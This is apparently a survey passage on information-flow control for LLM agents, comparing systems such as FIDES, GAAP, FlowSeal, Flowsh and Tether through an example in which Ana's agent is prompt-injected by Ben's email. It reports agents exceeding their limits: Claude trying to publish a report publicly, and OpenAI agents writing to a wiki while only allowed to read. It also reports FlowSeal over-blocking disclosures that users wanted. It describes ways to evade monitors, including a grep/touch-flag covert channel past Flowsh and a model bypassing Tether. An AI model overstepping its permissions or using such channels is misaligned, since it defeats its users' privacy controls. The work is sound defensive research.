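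Choices are also hard to express. Ana may be willing to show Ben her marks for Tuesday or Wednesday, but not both. If the marks for both days are escape hatches, the agent may release both. She can write a single escape hatch that gives Tuesday's marks if Ben asked about Tuesday and Wednesday's otherwise, but the definition covers one run at a time, so Ben can still get both days by sending two emails.

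### Robust declassification

Robust declassification restricts who can trigger a release, which delimited release does not. It requires that an attacker who can manipulate the system learn no more about the secrets than one who only watches it. Ben can manipulate Ana's agent because it reads his email. If Ana asks the agent to send him Tuesday's free times, he gets the same information whatever his email says, so the release is robust. If the agent takes the day from his email, he can write "Wednesday" and learn something he would not have learned by watching, so the release is not robust.

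When the trusted-action rule of Costa and colleagues applies without the permitted-readers rule, it works as a declassification rule for agents. An agent may send data to people outside the list of permitted readers, but only if no untrusted text has influenced the tool call.

This rule limits who can cause a release but not what the agent releases. Sabelfeld and Sands note that declassification is trivially robust when there is no active attacker, so the rule does not stop an agent from mentioning the hospital visit unprompted. Delimited release would stop that, but it would not stop Ben from choosing the day, so Sabelfeld and Myers suggest combining the two.

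Several people may also have a say in one release, since the team meeting in Ana's calendar, for example, concerns her colleagues too. *Decentralized Delimited Release* describes a monitor that lets different parties add release policies while a program runs and still prevents laundering. The monitor blocks some secure runs, and the prototype handles only a small subset of JavaScript.

### Endorsement and why it cannot reveal secrets

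Robust declassification is inconvenient when Ben has a legitimate reason to influence the reply. If he writes that he is only free on Thursday, Ana wants the agent to use that. Someone must endorse the day he names before the agent may use it as if it came from Ana.

LLMbda has an operation for this, endorse, which takes a target label and a value. The result gets its trust from the target and its secrecy from the value. If the value has the label {U, S}, for untrusted and secret, and the target is {}, the result has the label {S}, so the program can treat it as trusted but must still keep it secret.

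Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data cannot weaken the protection of secrets. They call this result the insulated version of their noninterference theorem, and it applies to observers who may see data of any trust level. In the simple lattice, one such observer has clearance {U} and sees all public data, trusted or not. Endorsing a public value changes its label from {U} to {}, and this observer can see it both before and after. Endorsing a secret value changes its label from {U, S} to {S}, and the observer still can't see it. Like the main theorem, this one covers every LLMbda program, even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted inputs.

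The proof needs only a lattice that splits into two independent parts, so the theorem also holds with the parts swapped. In that form, it shows that declassifying data by lowering its secrecy label cannot make untrusted data look trusted. The theorem doesn't help Ana decide which secrets to release.

Her tools' policies can also reintroduce the danger. Suppose send_email releases private data whenever the decision to send it is trusted, as the agent form of robust declassification does. Endorsing Ben's text would then make the decision trusted, so send_email could release her titles. The theorem still holds for the labels, but the policy has made secrecy depend on trust.

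Garby and colleagues also considered what happens when a model writes the endorsements. If a program builds code from untrusted text, LLMbda runs the code with an untrusted program-counter label, and any result the code endorses stays untrusted. But if an earlier step has already endorsed the text, the code built from it counts as trusted, and its own endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues therefore sketch a stricter operation that marks each value it endorses and refuses any value already marked. They have not yet stated formally what this guarantees.

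### Answers with only a few options

Endorsing an answer is safer if the answer can take only a few values. In Garby and colleagues' example, a quarantined model reads an email and picks its category from a short list, and the agent uses the category as the subject of a reply. An attacker who wrote the email can change the category but cannot put other text into the subject line. If the list has n options, the attacker influences the agent by at most log₂ n bits, which is about 2.3 bits for a list of five weekdays.

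The program has to enforce the list, and the order of the steps matters:

```
w := endorse({}, answer);
if w is Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday or Friday
  then return w
  else return answer
```

The program endorses a copy of the answer before testing it, because a test on untrusted data makes the program-counter label untrusted inside the branch, where endorsement would have no effect. If the copy is on the list, the program returns it. Otherwise, it returns the original answer, still untrusted. The list must be fixed in advance, since an attacker who could extend it could get any text endorsed. Garby and colleagues leave a formal proof of the log₂ n bound to future work.

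FIDES makes its exception for small answers with typed outputs. It adds the type of the quarantined model's answer (yes or no, a choice from a list, or free text) to the answer's label, and orders the types by how much information they can hold:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string.

A tool's policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer but refuse untrusted text. FIDES puts this exception in the policy, while LLMbda puts it in the program as a visible endorse operation.

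The type bounds each answer separately. Two answers can hold two bits, but the join of two bool labels is still bool, so a planner that asks 16 yes-or-no questions can take in 16 bits while the label remains bool. There is also little evidence about how such exceptions work in practice. Costa and colleagues left constrained outputs out of their evaluation because most AgentDojo tasks did not need them.

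A cap on bits also does not limit the harm a choice can do, since whether to pay a bill is a single bit. If the agent lets Ben pick a weekday, he has 2.3 bits of influence and uses them to choose which 16 marks he receives. Small answers are even less reassuring for secrets. FIDES's types could be used to declassify as well as to endorse, but the answer to "Is the 14:00 entry a hospital visit?" is one bit, which is exactly what Ana wants to keep from Ben.

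Many tasks need answers that can't be chosen from a short list. An eight-digit account number holds up to 26.6 bits, enough to identify any account. In the AgentDojo banking tasks, LLMbda's agent endorses account numbers and amounts that it reads from files, and no useful cap applies to them. Garby and colleagues argue that the user's own instruction to pay the bill in the file justifies these endorsements. The two attacks that succeeded against the agent exploited this trust.

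### When the specification's author decides

The person who writes the specification can decide what to release before the agent runs. This works best for narrow, recurring releases such as free times. The writer can think about the rule without time pressure, a verifier can check the code against it, and nobody has to interrupt Ana. Ben also cannot influence the decision, provided that the rule does not let him choose the day.

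A declassification rule can reveal too much in a case its writer did not foresee. Releasing the average salary seems harmless in a company of 500, but in a company of two, each employee can use it to work out what the other earns. The program would still satisfy delimited release, because it releases only the average, which the rule permits.

### When the user sets standing permissions

*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) leaves declassification decisions to the user. Its system, GAAP, starts with no permissions and collects them as the agent works. It labels each item of private data and follows the labels through a plan that the model writes. Before a tool call discloses an item to an outside party, GAAP looks for a stored decision about that item and that party. If there is none, it pauses and asks the user to allow or deny the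 disclosure. GAAP stores the answer for later tasks unless the user chooses to share "just once". Users can also revoke a stored permission.

GAAP might ask Ana, "Do you want to share Tuesday's calendar with Ben?" It also treats the company that runs the model as an outside party, so it asks before showing private data to the model.

GAAP does not need to trust the model, the user's prompt or the data. In tests with seven attacks on each of 20 tasks, no attack got it to disclose private data without permission. Conseca, which has an isolated model write a policy for each task, let five of the seven attacks succeed on at least some tasks. GAAP completed up to 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent and took 6.7 times as long on two benchmarks.

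Storing answers cut the number of questions GAAP asked from 3.8 to a more manageable 1.5 per task, averaged over 100 tasks. Almost half of the remaining questions were about sharing data with the model. One early task needed 57 questions without stored answers and 7 with them. However, 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so they probably reused permissions more than a real user's tasks would. Conseca asked only 0.2 questions per task, because its agent often decided for itself that a disclosure was safe.

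Standing permissions suit stable relationships, such as Ana's with an airline that regularly needs her date of birth. They work less well when one item contains both harmless and sensitive information. GAAP passes the calendar's label on to whatever the agent derives from it, so if Ana agrees to share Tuesday's calendar with Ben, the permission covers the hospital sentence as well as her free times. Sabelfeld and Sands's non-occlusion principle for declassification requires that a permitted release not mask other leaks. GAAP meets this requirement only if the items are small enough. A developer can help by giving the output of free_busy its own label, so that Ana can allow its release while refusing to share the full calendar.

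A stored permission also does not record the purpose it was given for. If Ana lets her employer see a medical certificate for sick leave, GAAP will let the agent send it again for any other reason. Because GAAP does not protect the agent's choice of actions, an attacker may be able to trigger that second disclosure. Robust declassification would forbid this.

### When a person approves each action

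Asking the user about every action avoids stale permissions and lets them see the actual message. Ana would probably notice "I have a hospital visit at 14:00" if her agent showed her a short email once a day, but she is less likely to notice it in the fortieth request of an afternoon.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent, and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe.

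A controlled experiment in the 2026 article is better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and the prompts concerned commands, not private messages. Even so, a release rule that depends on frequent approvals looks weak.

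People seem to look harder at larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests asking Ana once, before the agent starts, whether Ben may have her free times for Tuesday, and then enforcing her answer in code. In any case, 62% of users had avoided repeated prompts by using a mode that skips them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

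### When a separate model decides

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approvals with a model that reviews each risky action. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' results, so text planted in a web page cannot influence it directly. Withholding the results serves the same purpose as robust declassification, but without a guarantee. The reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. In a case closer to disclosure, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

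In earlier tests, the reviewer missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. Likewise, "Tell Ben when I'm free" does not authorize the agent to explain why Ana is busy.

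*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a model for a narrower decision. In its system, FlowSeal, ordinary code intercepts every tool call that writes or shares something. If the agent has read protected records and the recipient is not authorized, the code sends those records and the proposed message to an isolated model. The model does not see the agent's conversation and returns a single word, SAFE or BLOCKED. It should answer SAFE only if nothing in the message derives from the records.

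Shim and colleagues prove that no information from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the isolated model wrongly answers SAFE. The theorem establishes that the agent cannot avoid the check, but experiments are needed to measure how well the check works. Across eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% completed by the best of five prompt-based defenses. In tests with one kind of attack, the leak rate rose from 0.5% to 24.9% when Shim and colleagues replaced the isolated model with a rule that always allowed the message. With a rule that always blocked it, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks.

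The isolated model fails mainly on paraphrase. It can miss a sensitive fact that has been reworded or placed inside a longer sentence, and it can block a message that mentions a record without revealing its contents.

FlowSeal was also overly cautious about releases that the user wanted. The harmless tasks did not require sensitive information, so Shim and colleagues ran a separate test in which sharing such information was correct and the data's owner would agree if asked. FlowSeal completed 32.7% of these disclosures, while four of the prompt-based defenses completed between 61.0% and 85.6%. Its agent also asked for consent less often, 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01.

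If Ana registered her calendar as a protected record, the isolated model should block even the plain list of free times, because the list derives from the calendar. The agent would then have to ask her for permission. A checker like this can reduce how many messages Ana has to review, but she or the specification's author still has to decide whether Ben may know when she is free.

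## Following data through shells, files and memory

FlowSeal can check every disclosure because each one passes through a tool call that its code intercepts. Checking them all is harder if Ana's agent has a shell, a tool that runs any command the model writes. A single call can start a script that opens forty files and contacts three websites, while the agent loop receives only the text of the command. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "git commit" inside a script that the agent wrote earlier, which a check on tool calls misses. The paper also examines the instructions for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. In 81% of the projects, at least one rule depended on the order of events or on where data came from, such as a ban on sending anything from a file of secrets over the network.

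FIDES relies on a declared read footprint R(f) for each tool. Nobody can write a useful one for a shell, because what the shell reads depends on the command it runs, and often on the contents of the files that command opens. The alternative is to record what each command reads as it runs.

### Flowsh, step by step

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, do this for Linux. Suppose Ben's email asks Ana to enter her free times on his booking site, and her calendar is a file that only she may read. Her agent runs two lines as one command:

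```
python3 free_times.py calendar.ics > times.txt
curl --data @times.txt ben-booking.example
```

The first line works out the free slots and saves them in a file. The second sends that file to Ben's site.

Flowsh runs the command in a sandbox, where it can exchange data with the outside only through files and a network proxy. Flowsh keeps one label, the shell label, for the command and every program the command starts. The shell label begins as the agent's context label, which here is ({Ana, Ben}, untrusted) because the context contains Ben's email.

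A monitor in the operating system's kernel records every file the programs open, and Flowsh joins each file's label to the shell label. When Python opens the calendar, the shell label becomes ({Ana}, untrusted). Flowsh pauses the programs if they open files faster than it can process the records. If it still loses a record, it uses the most restrictive label, because the command may have read any file.

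The proxy identifies each site or server that the command contacts, and Flowsh joins that endpoint's label before any data comes back. For a command c that opens the files F(c) and contacts the endpoints E(c), the final label is

ℓ(c) = ℓ_context ⊔ ℓ_arguments ⊔ ⨆ { ℓ(f) : f ∈ F(c) } ⊔ ⨆ { ℓ(e) : e ∈ E(c) },

where ℓ_arguments covers any variables that the planner inserted into the command.

Changes to files go into a temporary layer. The command can read its own new version of times.txt, but other programs cannot. When the command ends, Flowsh checks the final label against the policy for each changed file. In Kim and colleagues' configuration, most of the working folder accepts untrusted and private data, so Flowsh saves times.txt there. Files that may later run as code, such as a shell startup script, accept only changes with a trusted label. If any change breaks the policy, the user must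 approve or reject all the command's changes together, since saving only some could leave the files inconsistent.

Finally, Flowsh stores the label ({Ana}, untrusted) with the file times.txt rather than with its name, so the label still applies if the agent opens the file next week under another name.

The proxy refuses the upload. Flowsh allows a request if the shell label is trusted or the recipient is a permitted reader, and here neither is true.

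### Sent requests

If Ana rejects a change to a file, Flowsh deletes the temporary layer, leaving the file unchanged. It cannot undo a web request, because Ben's server may already have read it. Flowsh therefore checks file changes at the end of the command but checks each request before sending it. It uses the shell label at that moment, so a request that the command makes before opening the calendar can go through.

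When the proxy refuses a request, the command receives an error and continues running. Afterwards the agent can ask Ana to approve the blocked destination and then run a new command. Her approval covers that destination only for data with that label, and only during the new command.

A modifies clause can ignore a change that the agent later undoes. But once Ben learns of the hospital visit, the agent can't undo that, so a check on disclosure has to happen before he learns of it.

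### Web requests that only read

A request that only fetches a page can reveal private data through its address, like Ana's search for parking near the hospital. Flowsh therefore treats every request as a disclosure. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents wrote to a public wiki, although they were allowed only to read the web. Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher linked the same group of agents to tens of thousands of requests for one university news page. The requests reportedly left the agents' search queries and a user's access key in a public log.

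*Agent libOS* (2026) requires developers to declare whether each operation moves data in, out, both ways or neither. Reading a local file only brings data in, whereas fetching a web page also sends data out. Microsoft suggests using hints that some tools already provide. A read-only tool that stays within a closed system could always run, while one that reaches the open web could run only if all its arguments are public.

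Checking the arguments would not stop Ben from learning a title through his 26 links. Flowsh does stop this if the agent opens the links through the shell, because the shell label includes the context label and so covers the decision to make a request. Costa and colleagues rejected this restriction as unusable. Four of them also co-wrote the Flowsh paper, and their new experiments give some idea of the restriction's drawbacks.

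### Completion and approvals

Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 knowledge tasks of their own, such as planning a week from chat messages and a calendar, and on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. They ran each task three times with each defense.

Three of the alternatives are sandboxes with fixed permissions. The lax sandbox allows everything. The standard one protects critical files and limits the network to commonly used sites. The strict one blocks all writes and every site except package repositories. The fourth alternative tracks labels only in the agent loop, so it has to treat all shell output as untrusted and private.

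In the main test, the agent had to ask for approval before any call that its defense could not guarantee was safe. Under the lax sandbox, the standard sandbox and agent-level tracking, it had to ask before every shell command. A simulated approver refused the calls that an attack had influenced and allowed all others.

| | Knowledge tasks completed | Approvals per completed task | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
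|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 77.5% | 9.7 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 64.4% | 10.0 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 1.9% | 0 |
| Agent-level tracking | 60.8% | 1.8 | 67.8% | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 67.8% | 0.4 |

Flowsh needed far fewer approvals than the lax sandbox and completed somewhat fewer tasks. The Terminal-Bench result provides little evidence about privacy, because the researchers labeled all the task files in that benchmark as public and trusted. The knowledge tasks are closer to Ana's situation, since 14 of the 17 involve confidential data.

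The researchers also built 19 attacks on the knowledge tasks. They made the worst-case assumption that once the model had read the planted text, the attacker controlled everything it wrote. In 39 of the 45 runs in which the text reached the model, Flowsh's first request for approval concerned the attack itself. Ana would therefore usually see the dangerous request before she had grown tired of harmless ones. Kim and colleagues did not test whether real users would refuse it.

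They then removed the approver, so that Flowsh blocked everything it would otherwise have asked about.

| No approver | Knowledge tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 77.9% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 64.8% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 2.2% | 0 of 39 |
| Agent-level tracking | 35.3% | 21.3% | 0 of 32 |
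| Flowsh | 58.8% | 61.8% | 0 of 40 |

On the knowledge tasks, Flowsh completed only 6 of the 27 runs (22.2%) whose inputs were both untrusted and confidential, but all 24 of the others. Ana's reply to Ben belongs to the harder group, because his email is untrusted and her calendar is private. With the approver, Flowsh completed 21 of the 27 runs, with about 2.5 approvals per completed task. Costa and colleagues' pessimism therefore seems justified for an agent that works alone, but less so for one that can occasionally ask for approval.

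Flowsh completed all 15 runs with trusted, confidential inputs and never asked for approval, because its policy lets a trusted command send anything anywhere. This is the lenient combination of FIDES's two rules, which would let the hospital sentence through. Kim and colleagues note that a developer can remove this exception for trusted commands to catch the model's own mistakes. Doing so may require more approvals, but they did not measure how many.

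Flowsh also slows work down. A shell call took 0.4 to 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 seconds in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17–34% longer.

### Why Flowsh blocks harmless actions

Flowsh knows which files a command opened but not what the programs did with them, so it assumes the worst in several ways.

It counts opening a file as reading all of it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a similar system from Google DeepMind, makes a comparable assumption. This led to 17 of its 74 false alarms, when commands such as a text search across the whole disk opened files marked secret, whether or not the agent used their contents.

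Flowsh also assumes that every input influenced every output. If one command downloads a printer manual and prints Ana's calendar, Flowsh labels the manual private. This happens even if the command saved the manual before it opened the calendar, because Flowsh gives every changed file the command's final label.

Labels for whole files are coarse too. The script free_times.py does the same job as the free_busy tool and prints no titles. But the calendar file has a single label and Flowsh does not examine the script, so it treats times.txt as if it were as private as the titles. Everything from GitHub also gets one label, regardless of who wrote it.

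Finer tracking is possible but more prone to error. Tether uses a program's requests to the operating system to work out whether the program copied a file, combined several or showed one to the agent. If a command copies the calendar to another file, the copy becomes private but the agent's context does not. Early versions of Tether overlooked hard links, which are additional names for the same file. A model instructed to get around Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after two rounds of repairs. Flowsh avoids the problem with hard links because it attaches labels to the files themselves.

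Both systems still cannot handle some channels. When a command finishes, Flowsh ends every program the command started, which caused 21 of its 86 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. Tether cannot follow data through background programs or database queries, so the safe choice is to block them. Sistla and colleagues put 71.5% of the runs in LinuxArena, one of their two benchmarks, in this category.

Assuming the worst about everything a command did still leaves out what it did not do. Suppose Ben's email persuades the agent to run this:

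```
if grep -q Hospital calendar.ics; then touch flag; fi
```

If Ana has a hospital visit, the command creates a file called flag, and Flowsh marks the folder's list of names as private. Otherwise, the list stays public. A second command can then list the folder and open Ben's page only if flag is missing. When it is missing, the request goes through, and Ben learns that Ana has no visit. This leak requires the planner to keep the first command's output in a variable, because otherwise the context would already be private. Fenton's program leaks in the same way, but through a variable instead of a folder. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor like theirs, which watches one run at a time, cannot guarantee noninterference.

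### Labels in an agent's memory

Data can outlast a conversation in files or in an agent's memory. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to remember the details of an invoice, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has changed the account number, the danger appears only on Tuesday. Secrets can resurface in the same way. If Ana asks for a summary of the hospital's letter on Monday, and the memory keeps the summary but loses its label, the agent could use the summary in Tuesday's email to Ben.

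SPA saves each result with its label and a short description. The planner writes the description before any tool runs, so the description cannot contain anything from the result. When Ana makes a later request, the planner receives only the descriptions of earlier results. If the new plan requires one of those results, the planner adds a "retrieve" step, which loads the result with its original label.

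The planner must write the whole plan in advance, in a small language with six kinds of step. SPA then checks the labels through both branches of every condition, including the branch the agent will skip, much as Denning and Denning's compiler does. If the check fails, the request fails and the planner cannot try again, so SPA has no equivalent of CaMeL's untracked retry loop.

To test this, Girrens and Wang divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano.

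| | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Planner sees descriptions only, label checks on | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Hiding the stored values reduced performance only slightly. With the label checks on, the agent still retrieved a stored result in 89.9% of the cases where it needed one that an earlier request had saved. The checks caused most of the performance loss, mainly because they reject plans that pass untrusted results, such as an emailed invoice, to consequential tools.

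The attack figures are weak evidence for persistent labels because the attack hardly tests delayed injection, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, and it rarely succeeded even when the planner could see everything in memory. They report no test of accidental disclosures from memory.

### When tracking misses data

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, by Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), uses a simulation to examine how much protection is left if some flows escape taint tracking. An attacker fully controls the model, and a monitor limits the agent to calls that its task needs. If taint tracking reports that the agent has read untrusted text, a person also has to approve most of its remaining consequential calls. The simulation rates the worst action in each run from 0 to 10 and averages the ratings.

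As the chance that tracking works fell from 100% to zero, average harm rose from 0.22 to 0.69, the level with the monitor alone. With a weaker monitor that checks only the arguments of calls, harm rose from 1.61 to 2.38. The share of runs with a severe action stayed at 1.7%, because a person still reviewed the most dangerous calls whether or not tracking reported anything. Relaxing that review to save work raised the share from 1.5% with perfect tracking to 7.7% with none.

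These numbers depend on assumptions about how often reviewers make mistakes and how tracking fails, so they cannot be used to predict what would happen to a real agent. The simulation also tracks untrusted text, not secrets. But the pattern makes sense, and it supports keeping access lists underneath labels. If Ana's reads clause excludes the hospital's letter, the letter cannot leak through a gap in tracking.

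### Who assigns the first labels

Joins determine the labels of derived data, but someone has to label the original files, messages and websites. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, finds that researchers most often leave the labeling to the developer or administrator who sets up the agent. The alternative is to ask users, which assumes that they can say which tools or agents they trust.

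Kim and colleagues set the labels for their knowledge tasks by hand, for example by making a project folder readable only by the research team. Flowsh's completion rates therefore depend on someone labeling the data correctly. Tether assigns labels using rules that match file names, and gives everything else a default label. One of its sample rules marks any file called id_rsa, a common name for a private key, as secret. If someone copied the key to "backup.txt" before Tether started, the copy would get the default label.

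Services can label their own data, but the labels are often as crude as those from GitHub's server, which are based on whether a repository is private. Developers could also have a language model do the labeling. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model labeled 120 tools from their names, descriptions and input formats, and agreed with the consensus of three people on 85.7% of the labels for data sensitivity. But a tool's description reveals little about the data the tool will return. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives its labeling model a worked example in which a tool that reads a note has low sensitivity, which would be wrong if Ana's note contained her diagnosis.

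Ana will probably notice a label that is too strict, because it causes extra requests for approval, but nothing alerts her when a label is too loose. The mistake then carries over to everything the agent derives from the data, and to later sessions if the system stores labels with files. In Kim and colleagues' tests, for instance, Flowsh treated data from every website as public by default. Under that setting, a list of staff absences on Ana's company intranet would count as public if the agent could fetch it without logging in.

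A wrong trust label can expose secrets too. The same configuration trusts package repositories, although attackers can publish software there. If planted text tells the agent to install a malicious package, the shell is already labeled untrusted, so Flowsh asks before the package can send private data out. But if the model picks that package by mistake while working only with trusted data, the package's code also counts as trusted. It could then send Ana's calendar to any website without Flowsh asking her first.
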